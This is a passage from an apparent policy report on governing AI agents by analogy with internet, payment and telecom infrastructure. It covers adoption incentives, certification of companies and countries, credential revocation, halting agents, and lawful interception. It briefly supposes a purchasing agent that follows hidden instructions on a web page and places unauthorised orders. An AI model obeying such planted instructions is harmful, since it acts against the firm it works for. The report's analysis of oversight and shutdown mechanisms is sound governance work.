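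| RPKI | Signed records of which network may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | Recently reached 50% | Coordination between networks |
| IPv6 | A far larger supply of addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users | Doesn't work directly with the old version, so early adopters must run both |

IPv6 shows that even a standard with official backing and an obvious purpose can take decades to be widely adopted, though it isn't mainly a security measure. In each case the technology worked long before most people used it. The rates in the table measure different things, such as websites, domain names and users, so they don't give a precise ranking of the four.

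HTTPS and DNSSEC also differed in what happened to websites that didn't adopt them. Google's Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure" in July 2018, so a shop that stayed with HTTP risked scaring away customers. A computer that checks DNSSEC signatures rejects a false one but still accepts a name that has no signature, so website owners lose no visitors by ignoring the standard.

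RPKI lies between the two. Large carriers, beginning with AT&T in February 2019, reject routes that contradict a signed record but still accept routes that have no record. A network can therefore keep its traffic without signing anything, but signing protects it from impostors, and that protection improves each time another carrier starts checking. That may be why RPKI has spread further than DNSSEC despite being younger.

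### When compliance pays

A simple model brings these cases together. Suppose a member's traffic is worth *V*, compliance costs *C*, and a share *r* of its partners refuse traffic from members that don't comply. If all partners are equally important, staying out costs the member *r* × *V*. It therefore complies when

*r* × *V* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member's traffic is worth 1,000 and complying costs 100. The threshold is then 10 per cent. If 9 per cent of its partners refuse its traffic, the member loses 90 by staying out but saves 100, so it stays out. If 11 per cent refuse, it would lose 110, so it complies.

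Because of the threshold, a small increase in the number of early compliers can lead everyone else to comply. If every member faces these numbers and refuses non-compliant traffic once it has complied itself, nobody joins when 8 per cent start, but everybody does when 12 per cent start. A standards body with a small budget might do better to recruit a few committed members in one region, who mostly deal with each other, than to recruit the same number across the world.

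A small member whose traffic is worth only 80, however, would rather lose all of it than pay 100 to comply. The 6 per cent of Swift customers without a valid attestation accounted for less than 1 per cent of traffic, which fits this pattern, though Swift doesn't give their reasons. Cheaper compliance helps most with such members, as free certificates did with small websites.

The condition needs another term to cover the liability shift for chip cards. No partner refused a shop with an old terminal, so *r* was zero, but the shop expected to lose some amount *L* to counterfeit cards. The condition becomes *r* × *V* + *L* > *C*. A large electronics shop had good reason to buy a new terminal at once, while a café selling three-dollar coffees could wait.

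The model leaves out several things that could reverse its answer:

- Refusing traffic costs the refuser business too. The model takes *r* as given and doesn't explain why anyone would go first.
- Partners aren't equal. If a member does 40 per cent of its business with one bank in New York, that bank can bring it into line alone.
- Traffic can take another route. A call that one carrier would block may arrive through a carrier that doesn't check.
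- Members can pretend to comply.

The most serious omission, for any system based on attestations, is that members can pretend to comply. Suppose a false attestation costs 20, real compliance still costs 100, and half the partners refuse members they know to be non-compliant. Cheating then costs 20 plus 500 times the chance of discovery, so honest compliance is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 16 per cent. Without checks, getting more partners to demand attestations mainly increases the number of attestations rather than the level of compliance. STIR/SHAKEN, in which carriers grade their own customers' calls, has had this problem for years.

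### Who could refuse an agent

Most MCP servers are worth little to their operators unless popular AI applications connect to them. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and a few similar products could therefore push operators to comply, as browser makers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting gently, by having MCP's official developer kits warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server. Free automated scanning would lower the cost of certification, and large companies or public agencies could require it for critical servers.

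Someone must first decide what a certificate should test. Bucknall and colleagues note that the MCP specification still lacks many of the necessary security features, and that the maintainers of MCP's official registry have put off scanning servers' source code. AI companies also compete on how many tools their products can use, so an application that refused the many servers without authentication would look less useful than a rival that accepted them.

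The later a standard starts refusing non-compliant systems, the more existing systems it will cut off. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security disclosed that the official MCP kits pass a start-up command from a client's configuration to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the configuration can run their own program. One proposed fix would have let clients start only verified servers, but every existing server of this type would have been blocked from starting until its author published the right file. Anthropic replied that MCP treats the configuration as trusted and that each application's developer is responsible for protecting it. That answer is consistent with MCP's design, but it leaves thousands of developers to solve the problem separately.

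Services can refuse agents as well. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so it could require its signed agent identities at many sites at once. Payment providers have even more leverage, because an operator can easily replace a blocked web address but still needs somebody to process its payments. A provider that required a signed mandate would affect every agent that makes purchases, wherever its operator is based, but not agents that only read, write or copy data.

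Between rival countries, the inequality is most likely to fail because the traffic is worth too little. Suppose a Chinese operator's agents do 95 per cent of their business with Chinese partners. Using the invented numbers again, the operator would save 100 by not complying and lose only 50, even if every foreign partner refused its requests. Foreign demands work only once the two sides depend on each other, and governments that distrust each other often try to prevent that.

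### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A liability shift would disrupt trade less than refusal, because traffic would continue and only the party bearing the loss would change. Online card payments already use one. If a thief uses stolen card details, the shop usually bears the loss, but if the shop asked the customer's bank to authenticate the buyer and the bank did so, the bank usually bears it.

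Card networks could extend this to agents. A shop that checked that the AP2 mandate was valid would not be liable if the user later claimed never to have wanted the shoes, but a shop that skipped the check would be. If the agent's provider had signed the mandate without the user's consent, the provider would bear the loss. The signed receipts would provide the evidence, and the networks already have contracts that reach shops and banks in most countries. They would need new contracts with the agents' providers, some of which are not part of the card system today. As with chips, some of the fraud would probably move to payments outside the scheme.

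Outside payments there is usually no such network, so if a Korean company's agent corrupts a Danish firm's customer records, the Danish firm may have to sue abroad. European law offers limited help. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, and not for purely financial losses. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

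### Certifying companies and certifying countries

Peter Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that international standards could help countries coordinate on AI without a new treaty. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, and companies adopt them because customers ask for proof. Cihon recognised that the AI standards being developed at the time served commercial needs more than public safety, and urged AI researchers to help write them.

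In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors have since certified several large developers, including Anthropic. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a supplier can't infer from it that a particular agent will stay within its budget. Detailed technical standards have taken longer. Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that depended on them.

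*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each government enforces them at home. Governments that joined would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell such a country the chips and other inputs it needs to build AI. This would give a country whose agents do little business abroad more reason to comply, because its exports of cars and machinery would also be at risk.

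Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards. Airlines from a country whose regulator fails can't add flights to the United States, however careful they are. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law.

Inspectors can check an aircraft because it carries a registration mark and has to land at an airport, but AI leaves no comparable mark on goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design a gearbox, and the exporter has no reason to mention it. An agent's nationality is also unclear if a company in Dubai runs a Chinese model on servers in Ireland. The organisation could assign nationality by, for example, the country of the operator's registered office, but operators would then have a reason to register wherever certification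 was easiest. Shipowners have long done the same by registering vessels in lenient states.

The largest obstacle is that penalties are hard to impose on major powers, as the FATF found with Russia. Few governments would stop importing Chinese or American goods because an inspector had faulted how China or the United States supervises AI, and neither country is likely to let foreign inspectors judge its supervision. The threat of losing trade would work best on medium-sized economies, which don't produce most advanced AI.

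Three years later, governments have not created the organisation. The United States tried a version of the export controls on its own in January 2025, when the Biden administration divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before most of it took effect. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but neither can certify a country or restrict its trade. Certification could begin on a smaller scale with agents that make payments, since the FATF already assesses how governments supervise the banks and payment firms those agents would have to use.

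## Cutting off a participant

A hotel that receives fraudulent bookings from an AI agent can refuse the agent's requests. If the agent uses a credential, the issuer can revoke it, and every hotel that checks credentials will then refuse the agent too. Whoever controls the computer the agent runs on can halt the agent. A hotel can refuse requests without anyone else's consent, but this protects only that hotel. Revocation protects more hotels, but only halting the agent stops work that needs no credential, such as sorting through guest records it has already copied.

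The rules for connecting phone networks, banks and websites have long allowed access to be refused or revoked, but they very rarely let one member halt another's equipment. For example, a bank that loses access to Swift keeps its computers, staff and accounts.

| Case | Who decides | Legal basis | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States stopping phone or internet traffic | Any ITU member state | National law; the ITU Constitution reserves the right | Immediate | National courts for users, negotiation or arbitration for states |
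| Iranian banks on Swift, 2012 | EU governments | EU regulation | Two days after Swift's announcement | EU courts |
| Iranian banks on Swift, 2018 | Swift, under threat of US sanctions | Swift's own judgement about financial stability | Six months' warning from the US | No EU decision to challenge |
| Russian banks on Swift, 2022 | EU governments | EU regulation | Ten days after publication of the rule | EU courts |
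| US robocall database | FCC | FCC rules | Usually 10 or 14 days to respond to a final warning | FCC review, then US courts |
| Russia's .ru domain, 2022 | ICANN, which refused | No policy allowed it | Answer within days | None needed |
| Stolen phones | The operator that receives the report | Contracts, and national law in some countries | Often a day or two | Through that operator |

### The right to stop traffic

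Article 34 of the ITU Constitution, the treaty that binds the ITU's member states, lets a state stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must immediately notify the office that sent the telegram, unless the notice would endanger security. It may cut off other private communications, such as phone calls, on the same grounds, and the article does not require notice for these.

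Article 35 covers whole services and lets a state suspend all international traffic, or only traffic of certain kinds or with certain countries, including messages that only pass through its territory. The state must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General, but it needs no one's approval and doesn't have to give reasons. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility to users, particularly for damages. Another state that objects can negotiate or go to arbitration.

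During mass protests in January 2011, Egypt's government ordered operators to shut down almost all internet access for five days. The OECD estimated that the shutdown cost the country at least $90 million. Some Egyptians got around it by using landlines, which still worked, to dial modems abroad.

### Swift's disconnections

Swift describes itself as neutral and leaves sanctions decisions to governments, but as a Belgian company it must follow EU rules. In March 2012 EU governments forbade messaging companies to serve Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced the disconnection on a Thursday, and it took effect that Saturday afternoon. The decision affected some 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

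A bank could challenge its listing in the EU's courts, but the case could take years. Bank Mellat, which the EU had put on its list in 2010, won its case in January 2013 because EU governments hadn't given adequate reasons and evidence. The governments appealed, and the restrictions stayed in place in the meantime. The EU's highest court dismissed the appeal in February 2016. By then the nuclear agreement with Iran had led the EU to remove many banks from its list, and Swift had reconnected them.

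No EU rule required the 2018 disconnection. After President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in May, the US Treasury threatened to sanction messaging services such as Swift unless they disconnected Iran's central bank and other sanctioned Iranian banks by 4 November, according to a memo from FDD (2018), a Washington research group. The EU tried to stop Swift from complying by using its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to follow certain foreign sanctions. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), Swift suspended some of the banks anyway, citing the stability of the financial system. In its current account, Swift calls the step "regrettable" and doesn't mention the American threat.

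After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU had Swift disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reported that more than 100 Russian banks were under bans that cover financial messaging in July 2026. In November, the Commission's president announced another package that would remove about 60 banks from Swift, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026).

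The effect of a disconnection is hard to measure because governments usually impose other sanctions at the same time. Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012, but the EU also banned Iranian oil that July. The European Commission credits its sanctions with cutting Russia off from the global financial system, yet it expects the Russian economy to grow by 1.3 per cent in 2026. Disconnected banks can send payments through banks that are still connected, often in other countries, or use rival messaging networks. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that one round of sanctions targeted four financial institutions outside Russia for evading earlier sanctions or for links to Russia's own messaging network.

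### Removing carriers from a database

Since 2021, American phone companies have had to describe their precautions against illegal calls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other carriers are allowed to accept calls only from companies in the database, so a company that the FCC removes can't reach the rest of the US network. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, reports more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The FCC removed 1,203 companies on 25 August 2025. That order took effect immediately, according to *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

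For most faults in a filing, the FCC first gives the company a chance to correct them. If the company doesn't, the FCC orders it to fix the filing or explain itself within 14 days. If that fails too, the FCC removes the company. For wilful violations, the company gets one notice and 10 days to respond. The FCC has proposed shortening the 10 days to five, and has asked whether it should be able to remove the worst offenders without first giving them a chance to respond. On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies that had failed to act on its orders, and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them.

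Carriers must still put through emergency calls from a company the FCC has removed. The ITU Constitution similarly requires radio stations to accept distress calls from anyone. A removed company can return only if two FCC bureaus consent. In March 2026 the FCC ordered 35 provisionally reinstated companies to correct their filings or face removal again.

The removals are better evidence that the FCC enforces its filing rules than that removal reduces illegal calls. The companies removed on 25 August 2025 had left required information out of their filings, and the FCC's July notice gives no estimate of how many illegal calls the removals prevented. The database has since grown to more than 11,000 filings, perhaps partly because the FCC reminded resellers in February 2026 that they had to file too.

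Some operators also come back under other names. The FCC found that One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies it had previously told to stop carrying illegal calls. It also suspects that some filings belong to dummy companies, whose names a removed operator can start using immediately. It is considering whether to require companies, perhaps only those less than three years old, to provide a bank letter of credit, which would make each new name more expensive.

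### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit based in California, coordinates the internet's domain names. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it received a letter from Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. He asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other national domains, to help revoke the certificates of websites under them, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Root servers tell computers where to find each top-level domain. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reprinted the letter and ICANN's reply.

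ICANN refused all three requests. Its policies let it act on requests from the authorised parties in a domain's own country, but they don't let it disconnect that country because another country asks. Other organisations issue the certificates, and independent operators run the root servers. ICANN added that it had no authority to impose sanctions, and that taking sides would destroy trust in a system meant for everyone.

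ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation that condemned the invasion, argued that the refusal was consistent with international human rights law. Removing .ru would have affected independent Russian websites as well as propaganda. Russia could also have ordered its own networks to use a saved copy of the old records. Russians would then have still seen the propaganda, while people abroad would have lost access to Russian sites.

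Some supporters of sanctions wanted a narrower measure. Murphy (2022) reported that 36 technology policy experts, including current and former ICANN directors, had proposed a shared list of sanctioned domain names and internet addresses for networks to block. Such a list could target a military website without affecting a Russian hospital's, and each network could decide whether to apply it.

### Stolen phones and remote locks

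Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number. When an owner reports a theft, the operator can block that number on its own network and add it to a shared list run by the GSMA. Other operators can then refuse the phone, but many abroad don't use the list. In October 2025 London's police announced that they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Thieves also change the identity number, which is a crime in Britain.

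A phone blocked from mobile networks still works over Wi-Fi. In September 2013 Apple introduced a lock that makes a stolen iPhone almost useless in any country, because nobody can set it up again without the owner's password. Over the next six months, iPhone robberies fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco and iPhone thefts by 24 per cent in London, compared with the previous six months. Other things may have contributed, and thieves adapted by selling parts or tricking owners into revealing their passwords. Apple can offer this lock because it writes the phone's software and the phone contacts Apple's servers during setup, access that the phone networks did not have.

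Police have occasionally halted software across borders by taking over the channel its operators used to control it. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers. They used the servers to send the infected machines an update that deleted the malware in April. By November, criminals had started to rebuild the network.

### Why revoking web certificates worked poorly

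A thief who copies the secret key of a bank's website can impersonate the site until its certificate expires, unless the certificate authority revokes the certificate and browsers detect the revocation. At first, certificate authorities published lists of revoked certificates, which grew too large for browsers to download constantly. Later they ran servers that a browser could query about a single certificate. These queries slowed down the page and revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting.

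The servers sometimes failed, so most browsers accepted a certificate when no answer arrived. This made the check almost useless against a thief who controlled the victim's connection, because he could block the request. Google removed the online check from Chrome for most certificates in 2012. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that desktop browsers often skipped the check and that mobile browsers never made it.

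The industry therefore shortened certificate lifetimes, since a browser needs only a clock to check whether a certificate has expired. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the current schedule for these reductions in April 2025.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
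| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, and it switched off its online revocation check in August 2025. Revocation has also improved, since Firefox now downloads compressed lists of revoked certificates and can check a site's certificate without telling anyone which site the user is visiting.

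### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Let *R* be the time left before a credential expires, *I* the interval between a relying party's checks, and *D* the delay before news of a revocation reaches the place where the relying party looks. In the worst case, the relying party checks just before the news arrives. It then accepts the credential until its next check, a total of *I* + *D* after the revocation. If the credential expires sooner, the exposure ends then. So the longest exposure is

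min(*R*, *I* + *D*)

This holds only if the relying party rejects a credential when a check fails. If it accepts the credential anyway, as browsers did, an attacker can block every check and the limit becomes *R*. The table gives the longest exposure for a one-hour access token and a 47-day certificate, using invented checking times.

| Credential | Without reliable checks | With reliable checks |
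|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, just issued | 60 minutes | 6 minutes, if *I* is 5 minutes and *D* is 1 minute |
| One-hour token with 4 minutes left | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 47-day certificate, just issued | 47 days | 18 hours, if *I* is 12 hours and *D* is 6 hours |
| 47-day certificate with 10 hours left | 10 hours | 10 hours |

An agent making ten requests a second could make 3,600 in six minutes, 36,000 in an hour and about 40 million in 47 days.

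The formula counts from the revocation, so if a company takes three days to notice that somebody has copied a credential, those three days add to the exposure. A short lifetime helps even if nobody notices, because a stolen one-hour token stops working within an hour. But many clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens. If the thief has that too, the exposure continues until the authorisation server stops issuing new access tokens for it.

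If relying parties reject whatever they can't check, a failure at the server that publishes revocations can stop honest agents everywhere. A relying party can reduce this risk by letting each successful check count for a few hours, but that makes *I* longer. A few hours' exposure may be acceptable for a hotel booking, but a system that controls a power station should probably check every time.

### Cancelling an agent's work

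Neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that an agent will stop when asked. The November 2025 version of MCP has a message for cancelling a request in progress, but the recipient may ignore it if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. In A2A, a client can ask another agent to cancel a task, and that agent tries but may reply that it can't. A2A also doesn't require the agent to pass the cancellation on to other agents it has involved.

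MCP's login procedure uses OAuth's method for revoking tokens. A client can notify the authorisation server that a token is no longer needed, which can then invalidate it. But an MCP server that checks tokens locally, by verifying a signature, will keep accepting the token until it expires unless it also checks with the authorisation server. MCP therefore recommends short-lived tokens. In A2A, revocation and token lifetimes depend on the login method the agents use.

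Kühlewind and Birkholz include an IETF design for status lists among the building blocks of their audit system. The issuer publishes a compressed file in which each credential has a position, and the value at that position shows whether the credential is still valid. A relying party downloads the whole file, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the party wants to check. The party can then check credentials locally, as Reece wants, but the file may be out of date.

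The IETF discussed cancellation at a meeting in Vienna in July 2026 about a possible working group on agent communication. The draft minutes, IETF (2026), describe a traveller who tells her agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The agent may have booked them through different companies, each using further agents. The proposal's backers argued that the web's existing transport protocols don't handle such partial cancellations across several parties. Pamela Dingle said that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Participants favoured forming a group by 154 votes to 51, but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38.

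The Stuttgart machine builder from the earlier example would face all these difficulties at once. At nine in the morning it authorises its purchasing agent for 24 hours. At two in the afternoon it discovers that the agent has followed hidden instructions on a web page, and revokes the authority. It is already evening in Singapore. If the supplier there downloads the status list every two hours and the list takes half an hour to update, the supplier may accept new orders until half past four, Stuttgart time. If it doesn't check the list at all, it may accept them until the authority expires at nine the next morning.

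Revocation doesn't undo orders the supplier has already accepted. The firm has to ask the Singapore agent to cancel them, and that agent has to ask the supplier, which may have shipped the sensors. The outcome then depends on the contract and its governing law. If the Singapore agent has used its own account to subscribe to a parts catalogue, the firm's revocation won't affect the subscription.

Shutting down the purchasing agent first, as the firm might instinctively do, makes the tasks it delegated harder to cancel if only that agent has a record of them and of how to reach the agents doing them. The firm would be safer keeping a list of delegated tasks in separate software, which could revoke the authority, send the cancellations and then halt the agent. A company could do this on its own systems without waiting for a new standard.

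### Who could order a stop

An agent's operator can halt it most directly. If the operator won't, a court or regulator in its country may be able to force it to. A cloud company can switch off the computer it rents to the operator, and a model's developer can close the operator's account if the agent reaches the model over the internet. Neither can stop an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware. A payment provider can freeze only the agent's spending.

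A German authority that wants to halt an agent in Vietnam needs help from somebody who controls the agent or its computer. The authority doesn't need Vietnam's help to order German companies to refuse the agent's requests. A foreign host might cooperate in a clear case of fraud, as police cooperated against Emotet, but probably not if the host's government supports the operator.

Someone also has to know whom to contact. At the Vienna meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an investigator can't rely on either to find out who is lastingly responsible for an agent. A standard could require each credential to name a responsible company and an emergency contact, and could require the contact to acknowledge a request to halt an agent within a set time, such as an hour. The relying party couldn't verify that the company had halted the agent, but others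 would have a reason to refuse agents from a company that never answered.

### Wrongful stops, and no stop at all

Even a well-meant revocation can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it hadn't properly checked whether some customers controlled their domains, and industry rules required it to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. There was no sign that anyone had misused them. Some customers ran critical services and couldn't replace their certificates in time. One, a healthcare payments company, obtained a temporary court order against the revocation, and DigiCert gave exceptional cases several more days.

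The power to halt agents is more dangerous politically if one country controls it. Swift's 2018 decision shows that a government can pressure a network based in another country into cutting off participants, without passing a law there. An international authority that could halt agents would face the same pressure, and anyone who stole its keys could stop a large share of the world's agents at once. Rival governments would be right to keep its halt command out of their systems.

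If a standard had no way to stop a harmful agent, each relying party would have to discover the threat for itself. At ten requests a second, an agent could do a lot of damage while hotels, banks and suppliers warned each other by email. Governments might then block all agents from a whole country, as Article 35 lets them do with phone traffic, which would also cut off thousands of honest operators.

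Standards can reduce both dangers by making stops narrow and temporary. A warning could name one credential, give a reason and lapse after 72 hours unless the issuer confirmed it. Relying parties could each decide how to treat a warning from abroad, and could still let through emergency messages and requests to cancel earlier orders. An honest operator named in a false warning would then lose up to three days' business with those who believed it, rather than spend years in court as Bank Mellat did.

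Short-lived credentials also suit rival countries better than a shared revocation service. If a Chinese issuer renews Chinese agents' credentials every hour, no foreign government can revoke them, and a European hotel can still refuse them. But the hotel depends on the Chinese issuer to stop renewing the credential of an agent that defrauds foreigners. If the issuer won't, the hotel can refuse that agent or, if the fraud continues under new names, every agent with a credential from that issuer.

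## Access for governments, and its misuse

Telephone standards already give governments access to private companies' networks. Most countries require phone companies to let police listen to a suspect's calls when a judge or minister has approved it, a practice called lawful interception. 3GPP writes the technical specification, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes it in Europe. ETSI's current version, dated July 2026, leaves it to national law which functions an operator must provide.

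### From warrant to wiretap

Suppose a judge in Lyon approves the interception of a suspect's phone. The specification divides the work into these steps.

1. The police, or in some countries the court, send the operator a warrant for one target identifier, such as a phone number. It specifies whether they want call data, content or both, and where to deliver the results. Some countries do this electronically, others by hand.
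2. The operator's administration function gives the warrant an identifier and works out which parts of the network handle the suspect's traffic. It then activates "points of interception" there.
3. These points detect the suspect's communications and copy them.
4. One delivery function sends the police the call data, such as who called whom and when. A second sends the content over a separate channel. The warrant's identifier lets the police match the two.
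5. When the warrant expires or the police withdraw it, the administration function ends the interception everywhere in the network.

Because call data and conversations use separate channels, a warrant for call data alone doesn't give the police the conversation. The design also restricts what everyone else can see.

| Party | What it can see | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| The police force with the warrant | The call data or content the warrant covers | The rest of the network's traffic |
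| Another agency tapping the same phone | The results of its own warrant | The first agency's interception |
| The operator's authorised interception staff | Warrants and targets | Nothing about who is under surveillance |
| The operator's ordinary equipment and staff | Normal traffic | Who is under surveillance |

ETSI treats the list of targets as the most sensitive information in the system. An operator can copy the list to every point of interception, so that each can detect a target's phone as soon as it connects. This is the simplest arrangement and probably the riskiest, because a break-in at any point reveals every target. Alternatively, the operator can keep the list in one place and have each point check it whenever a phone connects. Each check takes time, so the operator must delay every customer's connection slightly, store events until the result arrives, or risk missing some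 of them.

The equipment must also be able to record each time somebody adds, changes, retrieves or deletes an interception. Logging is on by default, but the operator chooses which events to log and how long to keep the logs.

Nothing in this design checks whether a warrant is justified, so it works equally well in a country with independent judges and in one where the security service writes its own warrants. That helps explain why rival countries can share it. Chinese, American and European standards organisations all belong to 3GPP, and none of their governments gains access to another's network through the interception functions, because each operator delivers intercepted data to the authorities of the country where it operates.

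### The IETF's refusal

The IETF faced the same question in 1999, when engineers working on internet telephony asked whether to include wiretapping features. Its leaders opened a mailing list, which nearly 500 people joined, and then held a debate at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few people supported the features, many opposed them, and a sizeable share abstained. In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards.

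In the policy, the IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong. It argued that an international body was the wrong place to meet the requirements of such different national laws. It also argued that a hidden function makes a protocol more complex, which tends to create security flaws even when the function is not in use. Police could already intercept unprotected traffic with existing network tools, and the IETF saw no engineering solution for traffic that users had encrypted themselves.

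Supporters of the features argued that if governments were going to require interception anyway, the IETF could make it as secure as possible and, as IETF leaders put it when they opened the debate, "ensure a reliable audit capability". They were right that governments would require interception. In October 2004 Cisco, which makes network equipment, published its own interception design through the IETF's document series. The IETF's leadership attached a note explaining why such designs were a matter for Cisco and not for IETF standards. *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005) pointed out that one of the design's three authors was Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy.

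So the IETF's refusal didn't prevent interception, but it kept the function out of protocols that every country uses. Operators could leave it out in countries that didn't require it. The IETF also asked designers to publish their interception methods and any known weaknesses, so that outsiders could give them some of the scrutiny that formal standardisation would have provided.

### Taps without a warrant in Athens

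Intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network from around the time of the 2004 Olympics until March 2005, when Vodafone removed the software they had used. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and senior officials, and the mayor of Athens. The government told the public in February 2006, and Greece's communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million that December. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a man who had worked at the US embassy.

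The intruders had taken over interception functions that came with the network's equipment. Vodafone hadn't bought the management system that normally controls them, so the network lacked the part that would have matched each tap to a warrant and recorded it. The case supports the IETF's point that a tool built for one purpose will be used for other purposes too. It also supports the people who wanted proper audit, since the intruders' work would at least have been harder if a standard had made interception unusable without the management system.

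### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's own system

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. They had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some of the information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine American providers, including Verizon and AT&T. Its targets included Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

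The official statement confirms that the hackers obtained data about court-ordered surveillance, but not that they used the interception equipment to listen to calls. That data may not have been their main aim, since officials told reporters in December 2024 that the hackers seemed to want broad access to Americans' information (Fortune, 2024). But a list of surveillance targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it shows which of the service's own agents the other side has discovered.

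A more recent breach affected the government's end of the system. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The network held records of the numbers that monitored phones had called or been called by. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the intruders had probably obtained the phone numbers of people under surveillance. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident" and, in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine, traced the access to a third party. An operator that fully followed ETSI's specification couldn't have prevented this, because the data had already left its network.

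Secrecy about weaknesses has made such systems harder to fix. In 2022 a report for CISA on SS7 and a newer signalling protocol, not on interception systems, warned that attackers anywhere in the world could easily compromise American phone networks. CISA withheld it for four years, until EPIC, a privacy group, obtained it through a lawsuit and released it in November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden believes that earlier publication could have prevented the Salt Typhoon hacks. That seems doubtful. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites two former officials who said the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance and got into the networks another way. But the delay did deprive phone companies' customers and Congress of a reason to demand better security. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would still rely on voluntary practices, according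 to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

In December 2024, CISA advised likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which an operator can't read. That protects against intruders in the phone network, but it also prevents governments from obtaining the content of those messages with an ordinary interception warrant.

### The US Treasury and Swift's records

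Swift never built an interface for governments, but the US government obtained its data on a large scale. Swift kept copies of its payment messages in the Netherlands and in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to the Virginia centre to trace terrorists' money. The subpoenas also covered payments between European banks, because copies of those messages were stored in Virginia.

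Swift couldn't pick out the messages that mentioned a particular suspect, so it handed over large batches for the Treasury to search. It negotiated safeguards that limited the searches to terrorism investigations, required an outside firm to audit them, and allowed Swift's representatives to object to them. The banks' customers knew nothing about the programme until American newspapers disclosed it in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that September that Swift had broken Belgian law, but closed the case in 2008 with a much more favourable judgement.

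Swift then opened a centre in Switzerland and, from the start of 2010, kept messages between European banks only in Europe. A subpoena in Virginia no longer covered those messages, so the United States needed the EU's agreement to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement in February 2010, and a second took effect that August.

Under the agreement, the Treasury sends its request to Swift and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol must confirm that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible before Swift provides the data. Each search must start from evidence that the person being searched for has a link to terrorism, and the Treasury may not mine the data for patterns. Within five years, it must delete any data it hasn't extracted. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block a search. European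 governments can also ask the Treasury to search on their behalf.

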